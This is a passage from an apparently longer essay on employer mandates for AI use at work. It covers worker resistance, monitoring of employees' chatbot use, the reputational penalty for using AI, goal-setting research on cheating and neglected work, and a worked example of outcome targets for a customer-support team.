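People may also resist AI because it makes them less important, even if their jobs are safe. Harvard professors Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang see a threat to people's sense of competence as the main obstacle to adoption. They describe three forms of that threat. In "role compression", people keep their title but the machine takes over the part of the job that made them valuable. In "control shift", people still do the work but the algorithm makes the decision. In "span erosion", people keep their decisions but influence less of the process around them, like a manager who hears about a case only when the system flags a problem.

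Zhang gives the example of a recruiter who used to read every application and choose the best candidates, but now receives a shortlist from an AI system. A promise not to lay off recruiters would be welcome, but it wouldn't give them back the job of choosing. Narayandas says people in this position smile but don't adopt the tool, which the two professors call "symbolic adoption". He recalls salespeople who refused to enter data into early sales software because it might expose how they really won deals.

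His claim that such reactions are "not rational" seems too strong. The salespeople had a valuable secret and were right that the software would reveal it, much like the divisional accountants in Markus's study. A manager can ease wounded pride by describing AI as support for the expert. But if the expert really will lose influence, the firm needs to offer some other responsibility in return, because reassurance won't prevent the loss.

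Doubts about quality are more straightforward. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), 47% of product managers without staff of their own said poor or inaccurate output limited their use of AI, and 37% said they had too little time to experiment. A quarter said nothing limited it. Respondents could choose several reasons, so the survey doesn't show which mattered most. Better tools will remove some of these doubts, but because of the learning trap, staff who gave up on an older model may not notice the improvement.

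*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) found that employees quickly gave up on a company's human-resources AI assistant after it gave wrong or irrelevant answers. For complex or risky questions, they preferred to check source documents or ask a person. The company told users that they were responsible for whatever they did with the assistant's answers. One participant wondered how anybody could make staff use it when staff knew they carried the risk.

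Making people answer for the work they send helps prevent careless AI use, but it is fair only if they can decide when to trust the tool. An employer that mandates AI for a task and then blames the worker for the tool's mistakes makes the choice but leaves the worker with the risk. The employer could either require AI and accept responsibility for errors that a careful check would have missed, or leave both the choice and the responsibility with the worker.

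A smaller group objects to AI on moral grounds. Some writers and artists think AI companies trained their models on their work without permission, while other people object to data centres' electricity use or to helping build systems they consider dangerous. Showing these workers that AI saves time, or teaching them to use it, doesn't address their objections. The number of people with such objections is hard to estimate, because someone who thinks a chatbot is built on theft may find it easier to tell a manager that it is inaccurate. They can decline to use AI in a voluntary programme, but under a mandate they have to comply, pretend or risk punishment. An employer that insists may lose a good worker over a task that a colleague would have gladly done with AI.

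### Being watched

Anthropic's interviews also support the claim that pressure from above makes people feel watched. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that top-down automation could cause job insecurity, fear of surveillance and resistance from the experts whose help a project needed. Anthropic sells AI to employers, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

Some of the surveillance is detailed. According to 虎嗅网, some managers start the day with an AI-generated report on each employee's workload and error rate, and can immediately ask why someone slowed down during a particular hour. An engineering executive said that people now need their boss's AI agent, as well as their boss, to understand their work. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate with each other in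 ways that let AI collect the information.

Mandates mostly require employers to monitor how staff use AI rather than what they produce, and a prompt can reveal what someone doesn't know. *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a new product that lets employers monitor staff's conversations with Claude. A senior accountant may decide not to ask a basic question about spreadsheets if her manager might read it. Beginners need to ask such questions, so an employer that reads everyone's chats may discourage the learning it is paying for. It can reduce this problem by looking only at team totals, or by keeping the text of conversations private unless it suspects serious misconduct.

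### What control does to motivation

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, the best-known account of why compulsion might backfire. They argue that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, or acting by their own choice; competence, or feeling capable; and relatedness, or feeling connected to others. Motivation can range from fully controlled, as when someone acts only to avoid a fine, to fully autonomous, as when they enjoy the activity. In between, people may act because they accept the purpose of a task they don't enjoy. According to the theory, pressure moves people towards the controlled end, where they do what the rule requires and little more.

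In a 1971 experiment, Deci paid some students to solve puzzles. Once the pay stopped, they spent less of their free time on the puzzles than students who had never been paid. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan reviewed 128 experiments of this kind and found that rewards for doing or completing an interesting task tended to reduce people's later interest in it, while praise tended to increase it. Other psychologists dispute how generally rewards reduce interest, and the effect hardly appears when the task was boring to begin with.

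Under this theory, a manager who explains the reason for a requirement, acknowledges that it may be unpleasant and leaves people some choice in how to meet it should do less damage than one who sets a quota and a fine. Charity Majors's mandate, which came with a timetable, help and an honest explanation, is therefore much better than the 200-query rule.

Researchers have barely tested these predictions on AI mandates directly. Employees who had to use AI described a loss of motivation to Karunakaran and his colleagues, which fits the theory. But those employees were already under different rules from the others, and firms that compel AI use may be worse places to work. A proper test would randomly assign some teams to a mandate, measure their motivation, and then lift the mandate to see who keeps using AI.

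The education company's trial in China came closest to that design, and its result looks like the opposite of Deci's. After three weeks without a choice, salespeople voluntarily used the algorithm more. But the trial measured use, which can rise because people have learned that a tool saves effort, even if they enjoy their work less. The salespeople had also never found clicking a matching button interesting, so they had little enjoyment to lose. The theory gives more reason to worry about novelists, designers or programmers whose employers require them to hand the enjoyable part of their job to AI.

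### The penalty for being seen to use AI

People often think less of someone who uses AI, so complying with a mandate may harm a worker's reputation. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether workers avoid AI for this reason. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers on the job platform Upwork to sort images for half an hour. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change the answer. Each earned $10, and 30% would be invited back at double the rate, based partly on a human-resources specialist's evaluation.

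Almog randomly varied whether the evaluator saw only a worker's final accuracy or also how often the worker had changed an answer to match the AI. He told all the workers that the evaluator had instructions to judge how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI, so in principle they had no reason to hide their reliance on it.

| | Evaluator saw accuracy only | Evaluator also saw reliance on AI |
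|---|---|---|
| Answers changed to match the AI | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

People whose AI use was visible followed fewer recommendations and made more mistakes. They were no better at choosing which recommendations to follow, and although they spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, those answers were no more accurate. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew about their strong record on the platform made no difference.

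Almog also let workers choose which quality their public feedback would emphasise. When the feedback would reveal their AI use, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled. They apparently worried more about seeming unable to decide for themselves than about seeming lazy or unskilled.

The fear had some basis. When Almog asked returning workers to evaluate one another, and tied their pay to picking accurate partners, they marked each other down slightly more for accepting three extra recommendations than for one wrong answer. But a rough calculation suggests that workers overreacted. Visibility reduced accepted recommendations by 4.3 per 100 images and correct answers by 2.7, so accepting three more recommendations would have produced nearly two more correct answers. If the specialists judged as the workers did, following the AI more would have improved a worker's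 rating despite the penalty.

These freelancers were sorting images for an unfamiliar client that hadn't said it wanted more AI use. Under a mandate, being observed can instead lead people to use AI more, as when the Microsoft engineer gave the AI pointless tasks to avoid seeming to use it too little. In both cases, people adjusted their AI use to suit an observer, and their work suffered.

In spring 2026, Atlassian tested whether readers penalise colleagues for using AI. It showed 961 American knowledge workers the same email summarising a business proposal, with a note that either said the hypothetical colleague had used AI or didn't mention it. Readers who knew about the AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. Atlassian adds that they rated the colleague "10x lazier", but a ratio like that can come from a very small starting number.

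The colleague's explanation made some difference. When the note said that AI had helped to support the team and client, 51% would recommend the colleague, compared with 43% when it said that AI had saved an hour. Employers want to hear about time saved, but saying so honestly hurt the colleague more. Both explanations did worse than saying nothing.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann at the University of Arizona likewise found that people, even those who often use AI themselves, trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. Staying silent is risky too, because their findings suggest that trust falls further when someone else reveals the AI use, according to another university account of the research.

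A mandate puts workers in a difficult position. Suppose an analyst has to use AI on three working days in four, and her manager can see whether she does. If she tells a client that AI helped with a report, the client may trust the report less. If she doesn't, the client may find out later, and the firm's permanent log could expose her. Refusing to use AI would protect her reputation with the client but hurt her performance review. Her manager may also share the client's prejudice, and give her credit for using AI while privately doubting her ability.

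Supporters of mandates can reasonably reply that AI use damages someone's reputation partly because it sets them apart. If everyone has to use AI, colleagues can't infer anything about a particular person's effort or judgement from the fact that they use it. Atlassian found that the laziness penalty almost disappeared among people whose workplaces celebrated AI, and these people rated AI users as more efficient. But Atlassian didn't randomly assign people to those workplaces, and many of them were probably in technology firms that attract AI enthusiasts. Celebrating AI use is also different from requiring it. A firm could reduce the stigma by having senior people openly show how they use AI, including where it failed, and by adding a standard note about AI to every report so that nobody has to disclose their use individually.

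### Layoffs, and managers who stall

An employer can make staff more hostile to AI by linking it to job cuts. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on millions of reviews by employees of American public companies on Glassdoor, a site where staff rate employers. Comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general, and those about job security were the most critical. Reviewers also complained of poor training and leadership. When a company announced layoffs because of AI, its employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative.

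Ma also found that companies whose staff felt better about AI were more productive, while executives' optimism about AI on about 10,000 earnings calls had no significant link with productivity. He concludes that hostility to AI lowers productivity. It may, but AI that works poorly would also lead to angry reviews and low productivity. People who write Glassdoor reviews also aren't typical employees. The change in attitudes after layoffs is more convincing than the general correlation because it compares attitudes before and after an event. However, firms that announce layoffs often have other troubles too.

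Middle managers can also hold back AI use, and a chief executive depends on them to enforce a mandate. Merritt and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025, with funding from the University of Notre Dame's ethics initiative. They randomly assigned each manager a two-minute video about AI's effects on productivity, its potential to displace workers, or general facts about AI companies.

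The video about displaced workers reduced managers' intention to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the comparison group's average, when about half would have if the video had no effect. Managers became less convinced of AI's benefits and more worried about its risks. They also planned to employ slightly fewer people, so they weren't protecting their teams by hiring instead of automating. They seemed to want to put off changes of any kind.

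The productivity video made no significant difference on average, probably because most of the managers already thought well of AI. But it did make managers argue for AI more if their teams used it little or their executives gave it little support. The experiment measured only what people said they would do just after watching a short film, and managers under a direct order may act differently. Still, it suggests that an executive who announces an AI mandate and a headcount target in the same speech may lose the support of the people who have to carry out the mandate. Narayandas says such announcements leave staff frozen, each hoping that somebody else will be laid off.

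### Where an employer can't simply insist

The law and collective agreements limit some mandates. In the United States, most employers must make reasonable adjustments for a worker with a disability, such as someone whose screen reader doesn't work with the required chatbot, unless this would cause undue hardship. They must also accommodate sincere religious objections unless this would substantially burden the business, a standard that the Supreme Court tightened in 2023. A purely political or economic objection to AI doesn't qualify. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, the elected body that represents staff, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to block one company's ChatGPT rules, partly because employees used the chatbot voluntarily through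 their own accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did. A quota that the employer checks against logs would be much harder to introduce without the council's consent. Under the agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, studios can't require writers to use AI.

### Which costs come from compulsion

Several of these problems would remain if a firm kept its AI programme but made taking part voluntary. Staff would still worry about their jobs, because AI can reduce hiring whether or not everyone has to use it. A recruiter would still lose influence to the shortlist. At the law firm in Karunakaran's study, paralegals in one division felt like cogs even though apparently nobody had required them to use LawBot. Clients and colleagues would still think less of people who admitted to using AI, and employees with a good shortcut would still have a reason to keep it to themselves.

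Staff would mostly stop faking AI use if it didn't count, because they would have no reason to. The evidence against compulsion is strong on this point, since staff at the Chinese company made far fewer pointless queries when their quota fell. Informal pressure can still cause some faking, as the token leaderboards did at firms that said the numbers didn't matter. The firm would also lose its main reason to monitor each person's AI use, though it might continue for security or cost reasons.

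A mandate's effect on motivation is much less certain. It could worsen existing fears, because workers who think AI will replace them can no longer avoid taking part. It also means that workers who doubt AI's accuracy or object to it on moral grounds can be disciplined for not using it. But the education company's forced trial didn't lead more people to leave, and no comparable experiment has measured how a year of compulsory chatbot use affects goodwill. The fourth premise is therefore well supported for usage targets that people can fake, but only plausible for a short trial or a mild review criterion.

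Dropping a mandate therefore won't remove most of the resistance at a firm that is cutting jobs and citing AI as the reason. A credible promise that nobody will lose their job for automating part of it would probably reduce resistance more, especially if staff could keep some of the time they saved. Such a promise is expensive because it rules out savings that may have been the reason for buying the AI, and an employer that breaks it will find it very hard to convince staff of another.

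## What outcome targets can and cannot do

Critics of AI mandates would instead set staff a demanding outcome target. Their fifth premise is that such a target creates enough pressure by itself, because staff who need better results will use AI where it helps and other methods where it doesn't. Decades of psychological research on hard goals support this premise best for work that people already know how to do.

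### Why hard goals can improve performance

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed goal-setting theory, which they summarised in 2002 after 35 years of research. They found that people with a specific, difficult goal usually outperform people who are only asked to do their best. This holds if people are committed to the goal, can reach it and get feedback on their progress. Under those conditions, people tend to perform better as goals get harder, until they reach the limit of their ability.

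A goal focuses people's attention, and they work harder and longer to reach it. It can also make them look for better methods. *Learning versus performance goals* (Seijts and Latham, 2005) describes lorry drivers at Weyerhaeuser, a forestry company, who received a difficult goal for daily trips from the logging site to the mill. The drivers began using radios to coordinate, so that a lorry was always there when logs were ready to load.

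Weyerhaeuser set a target number of trips and the drivers chose the tool to meet it, and critics of mandates expect something similar to happen with AI. But the drivers already knew how to use a radio, as Seijts and Latham point out. Anyone can type a question into a chatbot, but it takes practice to know which tasks it will get wrong and how to check its answers.

### When a goal to learn works better

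A hard performance goal can make people worse at a complex task they haven't learned yet. A novice golfer worrying about her score has less attention for her swing. Seijts and Latham recommend giving such people a learning goal, which is met by acquiring knowledge or skill instead of reaching a certain result.

They tested the idea with a computer simulation of the American mobile phone industry. Participants made decisions about prices, advertising and eight other areas over 13 rounds, each representing a year. After the eighth round, the industry's regulations changed, and strategies that had worked before became less effective. Some participants had a performance goal of winning 21% of the market. Others had a learning goal of identifying and carrying out at least six strategies for increasing their market share. The group with the learning goal won almost twice the market share of the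 group with the performance goal, which did no better than people who were only trying their best.

The advantage of outcome targets seems to depend on the task. In *The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals*, people produced more correct schedules on a simple task with an outcome goal than when they just did their best. On a complex task, a learning goal worked better than either. In the University of Waterloo's *Working smarter and working harder*, people did better on counting tasks at first by concentrating on performance, but eventually worked much faster if they had spent time learning shortcuts. The experimenters knew that those shortcuts existed, whereas an employee who spends a week learning AI may find that it doesn't help much with her job.

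Early AI use has much in common with the complex tasks. A claims handler who has to clear ten more claims by Friday will probably stick to the method she knows, because she could lose a morning trying a new one. A hard target may therefore keep her in the learning trap. Seijts and Latham advise employers not to set a performance goal until people know how to reach it. They call it "both foolish and immoral" to set ambitious goals without giving people the means to succeed, and then punish them for failing.

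An employer also has to word a learning goal carefully. "Find three ways to use AI" is a small mandate, and staff can invent examples to satisfy it. "Find three ways to answer customers faster" leaves the method open, but employees who distrust AI can meet that goal without trying it. If the employer thinks their distrust is mistaken, it still needs to show them good evidence or require a short trial.

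### Neglected work and cheating

Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *Goals Gone Wild*, argue that managers should treat goals like prescription medicine, dosing them carefully and watching for side effects. One side effect is that people neglect whatever the goal leaves out. They cite an experiment in which students proofread a paragraph with grammar and content errors. Students who were doing their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students given the specific goal of correcting only one.

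Adding a quality goal doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ordóñez and colleagues also cite a stock-selection experiment in which people had goals for both quantity and quality, and sacrificed quality when both goals were difficult. AI could make this worse because it makes it so easy to produce more. A target for the number of reports staff write would encourage workslop.

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested whether goals encourage lying. In each of seven rounds, 154 students had a minute to make words from seven letters. Some only had to do their best, some had a goal of nine words, and some had the same goal and earned $2 each time they reached it. The students then checked their own work and reported whether they had made nine valid words. They thought their claims were anonymous, but the researchers could match each student's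 claims to their word lists because a final round gave each student different letters.

| | Do your best | Goal of nine words | Goal of nine words, with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who falsely claimed nine words at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims in rounds with exactly eight words | 15% | 34% | 48% |

The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not statistically significant, so people may be tempted to lie to meet a goal even when no money depends on it. Most students were honest throughout, though. The goals also did not produce a statistically significant increase in the number of words, perhaps because the one-minute limit gave students little chance to persist. Schweitzer and colleagues note that goals may not increase cheating much where others can see people's results and hold them responsible.

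The American retailer Sears shows how much damage a badly supervised outcome target might do. In the early 1990s it set its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour. Staff overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs, and the chairman admitted that the company's goals had helped to create the problem. Customers paid for this, whereas staff who inflate an AI usage figure mostly waste their employer's money.

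Locke and Latham objected strongly to *Goals Gone Wild* in a reply called *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* reported that they accused critics of goal setting of relying too much on anecdotes. Of the cheating experiment, they wrote "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?", as quoted in the response by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*. Locke and Latham also said that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals.

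Ordóñez and colleagues agreed that the finding wasn't typical, but argued that few experiments on goals give people a chance to cheat. They also accepted that anecdotes can't prove causes, but insisted they were a good reason to do more research. Latham and Locke (2009), in *Science and Ethics*, then discussed what should count as evidence against goal setting.

Locke and Latham are right that the anecdotes are limited evidence. Sears, for example, paid its repair staff commission as well as setting a quota, so nobody can tell how much harm the quota did by itself. But hundreds of experiments in which people couldn't cheat don't show that cheating is rare.

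The dispute gives an employer little reason to prefer a usage target, which is also a specific goal and can have the same side effects. Ordóñez and colleagues warn that people may treat a goal as a ceiling and stop when they reach it. Gong and colleagues found that many users at the Chinese medical-device company did this, stopping at 200 queries.

### A target for a support team

A hypothetical customer-support team shows what a reasonable outcome target involves. Each agent works 40 hours a week and resolves an average of 40 cases, 8% of which customers reopen because the problem hasn't gone away. The company raises the target to 48 cases a week, with no increase in the share reopened, so agents have an average of 50 minutes per case instead of an hour.

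One agent reaches 48 by drafting her replies with AI. Another never uses AI but also reaches 48 because he knows the product well and rarely has to look anything up. If customers reopen 8% of each agent's cases, both have met the target and the company treats them alike. Under a usage target, the second agent would either fail or waste part of his week on prompts he didn't need.

The company should check that 48 is realistic. The average gain that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found among support agents would bring this team to only 46. Newer tools may do better, but people's gains will still differ. A novice who resolves 32 cases and improves by 30% would reach fewer than 42, while an expert who already resolves 48 wouldn't have to improve at all. Ordóñez and colleagues point out that a single standard will be too easy for some and too hard for others, but that individual standards can seem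 unfair. A target for the whole team's average may be better here.

Agents could also meet the target by choosing easy cases. Suppose half of the 40 cases are easy and take 30 minutes each, and half are hard and take 90. Customers reopen 4% of the easy cases and 12% of the hard ones. An agent who takes 32 easy cases and 16 hard ones finishes 48 in the same 40 hours without working any faster. Her colleagues must then handle the hard cases she avoided.

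Her reopening rate falls to 6.7%, which makes her look better. This measure helps catch agents who close cases before solving the problem, but the company needs another to catch those who avoid hard ones. It could weight each case by the time it normally takes, so that an easy case counts as half a case and a hard one as one and a half.

| What the agent does | Cases resolved | Weighted cases | Share reopened |
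|---|---|---|---|
| Works as before | 40 | 40 | 8% |
| Works faster on the usual mix | 48 | 48 | 8% |
| Chooses easy cases | 48 | 40 | 6.7% |
| Closes cases too early | 48 | 48 | 15% |

If the company requires 48 weighted cases and a reopening rate of no more than 8%, only the agent who really works faster meets the target. The 15% in the last row is an assumption, but an agent using the same trick would miss the target at any reopening rate above 8%. Agents shouldn't decide which of their own cases count as hard, since they would have a reason to exaggerate.

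These measures still miss some valuable work. An agent who spends a week rewriting a confusing help page resolves no cases that week, even if the new page prevents 30 cases every week afterwards. The manager needs to be able to give credit for that work.

A week is also too short to judge quality. Even if an agent's work stays the same, her weekly reopening rate could easily vary between about 4% and 12% by chance. Over 13 weeks, it would usually stay between about 7% and 9%. The company should also be wary of paying a large bonus at exactly 48 cases, because the students in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment lied most when they had just missed their goal. In another experiment, people cheated more when they had to reach a target than when they earned a fixed amount for each unit.

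Finally, the company has to allow for time spent learning. If agents spend two paid hours a week learning AI for eight weeks, they have time for 38 cases a week at their old speed instead of 40, so the target should start at 38. Each agent handles 16 fewer cases over the eight weeks. An agent who then reaches 48 a week makes up the difference in two weeks.

### A target that only AI users can meet

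If the company instead demands 80 cases a week, which nobody can do without AI, every agent has to use AI even though no rule mentions it.

Some Amazon software engineers told the New York Times in May 2025 that using AI was technically optional but had become necessary to meet output goals that affected their performance reviews, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. One engineer said he often had a few days to build a website feature that used to take a few weeks. He could do this only by using AI and cutting down on meetings where colleagues gave feedback and explored alternatives, he said in a passage quoted in jsr6720's *John Henry and the Steam Engine*. Futurism reported that another engineer's team had shrunk to about half its size but still had to produce as much code as before.

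Such a target is in practice a mandate for workers who can't reach it without AI. If one of them has a moral objection to AI, they are no freer to refuse than under an explicit rule. But workers can still choose which tools to use and leave AI out of tasks where it slows them down. Pointless prompts don't help them reach the target, so the employer doesn't need to count or read prompts to enforce it. If someone does find a way to reach the target without AI, the employer has no grounds for complaint.

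An outcome target may be harsher than a mandate in one respect. If the AI tool turns out to be useless, a worker who uses it as told has complied with the mandate but would miss the target. Employers could easily set such a target too high. A target based on what the developers in METR's first trial expected from AI would have required almost a third more tasks in the same time, but AI actually slowed them down enough that they would have finished about a sixth fewer.

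An employer could also use a hidden mandate to avoid paying for training, by insisting that AI is optional. An open mandate would be more honest. Before a company sets a target that seems to require AI, it should give some ordinary staff the tools and time to learn, and see whether they can reach the target within their normal hours. If the business can't survive without AI, its managers should say so and explain what help staff will get.

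### More work without a mandate

Staff may also take on more work even when no rule requires them to use AI. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a 200-person American technology company where employees had broad access to AI tools. Over eight months, Ye regularly watched people work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, "often without being asked to do so".

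In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business, Ye said that people attempted tasks that colleagues used to do or that nobody would have tried before. They sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and some ran several AI agents while attending meetings or reviewing code. They often enjoyed the momentum, but looking back, some felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye thinks this can become a cycle in which higher output raises expectations and people have to do still more to meet them.

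The study covers one company and has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the extra work AI caused. But it suggests that staff may come under pressure from their firm even without a mandate, and that this pressure can become excessive. Ye warns that constantly switching tasks and resting too little can impair judgement and lead to more errors.

Surveys suggest that expectations have risen for many AI users, but not all. About 30% of the public-sector AI users in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) said AI had increased how much people expected of them. The figure was more than half in South Africa but under 20% in Britain, the European Union and the United States. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) describes a poll of 1,068 Americans in computer-based jobs, in which 46% of AI users said their employers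 expected them to handle more. Hubstaff, which commissioned the poll, sells time-tracking software.

An employer can make this worse by raising the target whenever staff meet it. If agents who reach 48 cases must reach 56 the next quarter, they will learn to stop at 48 and keep any better methods to themselves. The W. P. Carey School of Business's *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (2016) describes research by Welsh and Ordóñez on people who faced one difficult goal after another. The goals increased motivation and effort at first, but the researchers linked the continued pressure to exhaustion and unethical behaviour.

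Richard Landers, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, is concerned about employers who raise expectations without openly changing the job. He told Sweeney (2026), in *How Managers Weigh Employee AI Use in Performance Reviews*, that companies hire people for one kind of work, and then a manager decides they could do it faster or better with AI. A company could avoid much of this problem by promising not to change a target for a year and letting staff keep part of the time they save. Ye also recommends protecting time for concentrated work and handling non-urgent AI output in batches, so that people aren't reacting to it all day.

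### Work that is hard to judge by results

Outcome targets suit support teams better than researchers. A scientist can spend a year on a sensible experiment and learn only that an idea was wrong. The university could count her published papers instead, but Ordóñez and colleagues warn that this may lead academics to neglect teaching and the importance of their research. AI makes the count even less informative, because it can help people write more papers without discovering anything more. Counting her AI use would rarely help either, because she could easily pad the number.

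Setting targets for care is also difficult because staff can often improve a number by giving patients less of what they need. A nurse could see more people in a day by cutting short a conversation with someone who is frightened. Managers can also falsify the number. In a 2014 scandal at the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to American veterans, leaders facing a demanding goal for waiting lists created a fake list.

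In shared work, an individual target may discourage people from helping each other. A senior programmer who spends a day finding faults in a colleague's AI-generated code may get no credit for it toward her own target. On long projects, a quarterly target can encourage people to postpone work that won't produce results until next year. Ordóñez and colleagues cite research in which companies that frequently reported quarterly earnings were more likely to meet analysts' forecasts but tended to invest less in research and development.

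In these cases, someone who understands the work has to judge it, using numbers as part of the evidence. Sweeney describes a media company that judged AI projects by whether the direction was reasonable, whether staff had tested their assumptions and whether they could show that AI had advanced innovation, rather than by whether the projects succeeded. The first two criteria would suit almost any research project, with or without AI. They let employees try something difficult without being punished if it fails, but they also give a biased or badly informed manager more influence.

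### Rewarding groups and sharing what works

By July 2026 some companies were changing their incentives for AI use as costs rose, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026). In HRM Asia's *Incentives for AI use*, Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, proposes replacing quotas and incentives for using AI with time and resources for groups that already have a clear idea of what to change. Groups that succeed would then show colleagues what they did and how, and the company would reward groups that used AI to make a real improvement to how work gets done.

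Cappelli focuses on groups because useful changes often affect several jobs, and no employee can make them alone. One support agent can draft replies with a chatbot, for example, but the whole team has to agree on a new way of sorting incoming cases. He compares this approach with lean production, in which factory workers took responsibility for improving quality and productivity in their own areas. He adds that people must be able to fail without punishment and must see some benefit for themselves, because they have no reason to try if higher productivity only brings them more of the same work.

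The proposal avoids most of the problems with usage targets, but Cappelli doesn't offer a trial comparing it with a mandate. He also concedes that it is difficult to measure whether work has improved. If a company rewards only improvements that involve AI, it still favours one method over others. A support team that prevents 30 cases a week by rewriting a help page deserves as much credit as one that prevents 30 with a chatbot.

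Group rewards can weaken each person's incentive. If ten agents share a bonus equally, an agent whose extra work adds $1,000 to it receives only $100. Colleagues may pressure anyone who leaves the work to others. But a company can't assume that a goal will affect a group the way it affects an individual, because the motivational processes differ, as *Goal setting in teams* notes.

Demonstrations are a simpler way to spread useful methods. In *Stop forcing AI tools on your engineers*, Anton suggests cutting the workload of a few enthusiastic engineers by 20% so that they can experiment, then sharing what worked across the company. He points to the software company monday.com, which spent five weeks exploring AI. Employees gave talks about methods they already used, led workshops and took part in weekly demonstrations, which attracted 127 submissions. They had to show what was working, what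 had failed and what they had learned. Sharing failures could be particularly useful, because it could save colleagues from repeating them.

We can't tell from the number of submissions whether monday.com built better products. Anton also disliked the company's claim that the exercise involved no trade-off with its planned work. Five weeks of exploration must take time from something, and staff are more likely to join in if their managers admit it.

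Demonstrations may work best alongside a group reward, because an employee with a good shortcut may otherwise keep it secret. Suppose an agent on a team of ten finds a way to resolve eight more cases a week. If only she uses it, the team gains eight cases. If everyone uses it equally well, the team gains 80, and her share of any bonus for the extra cases is ten times as large.
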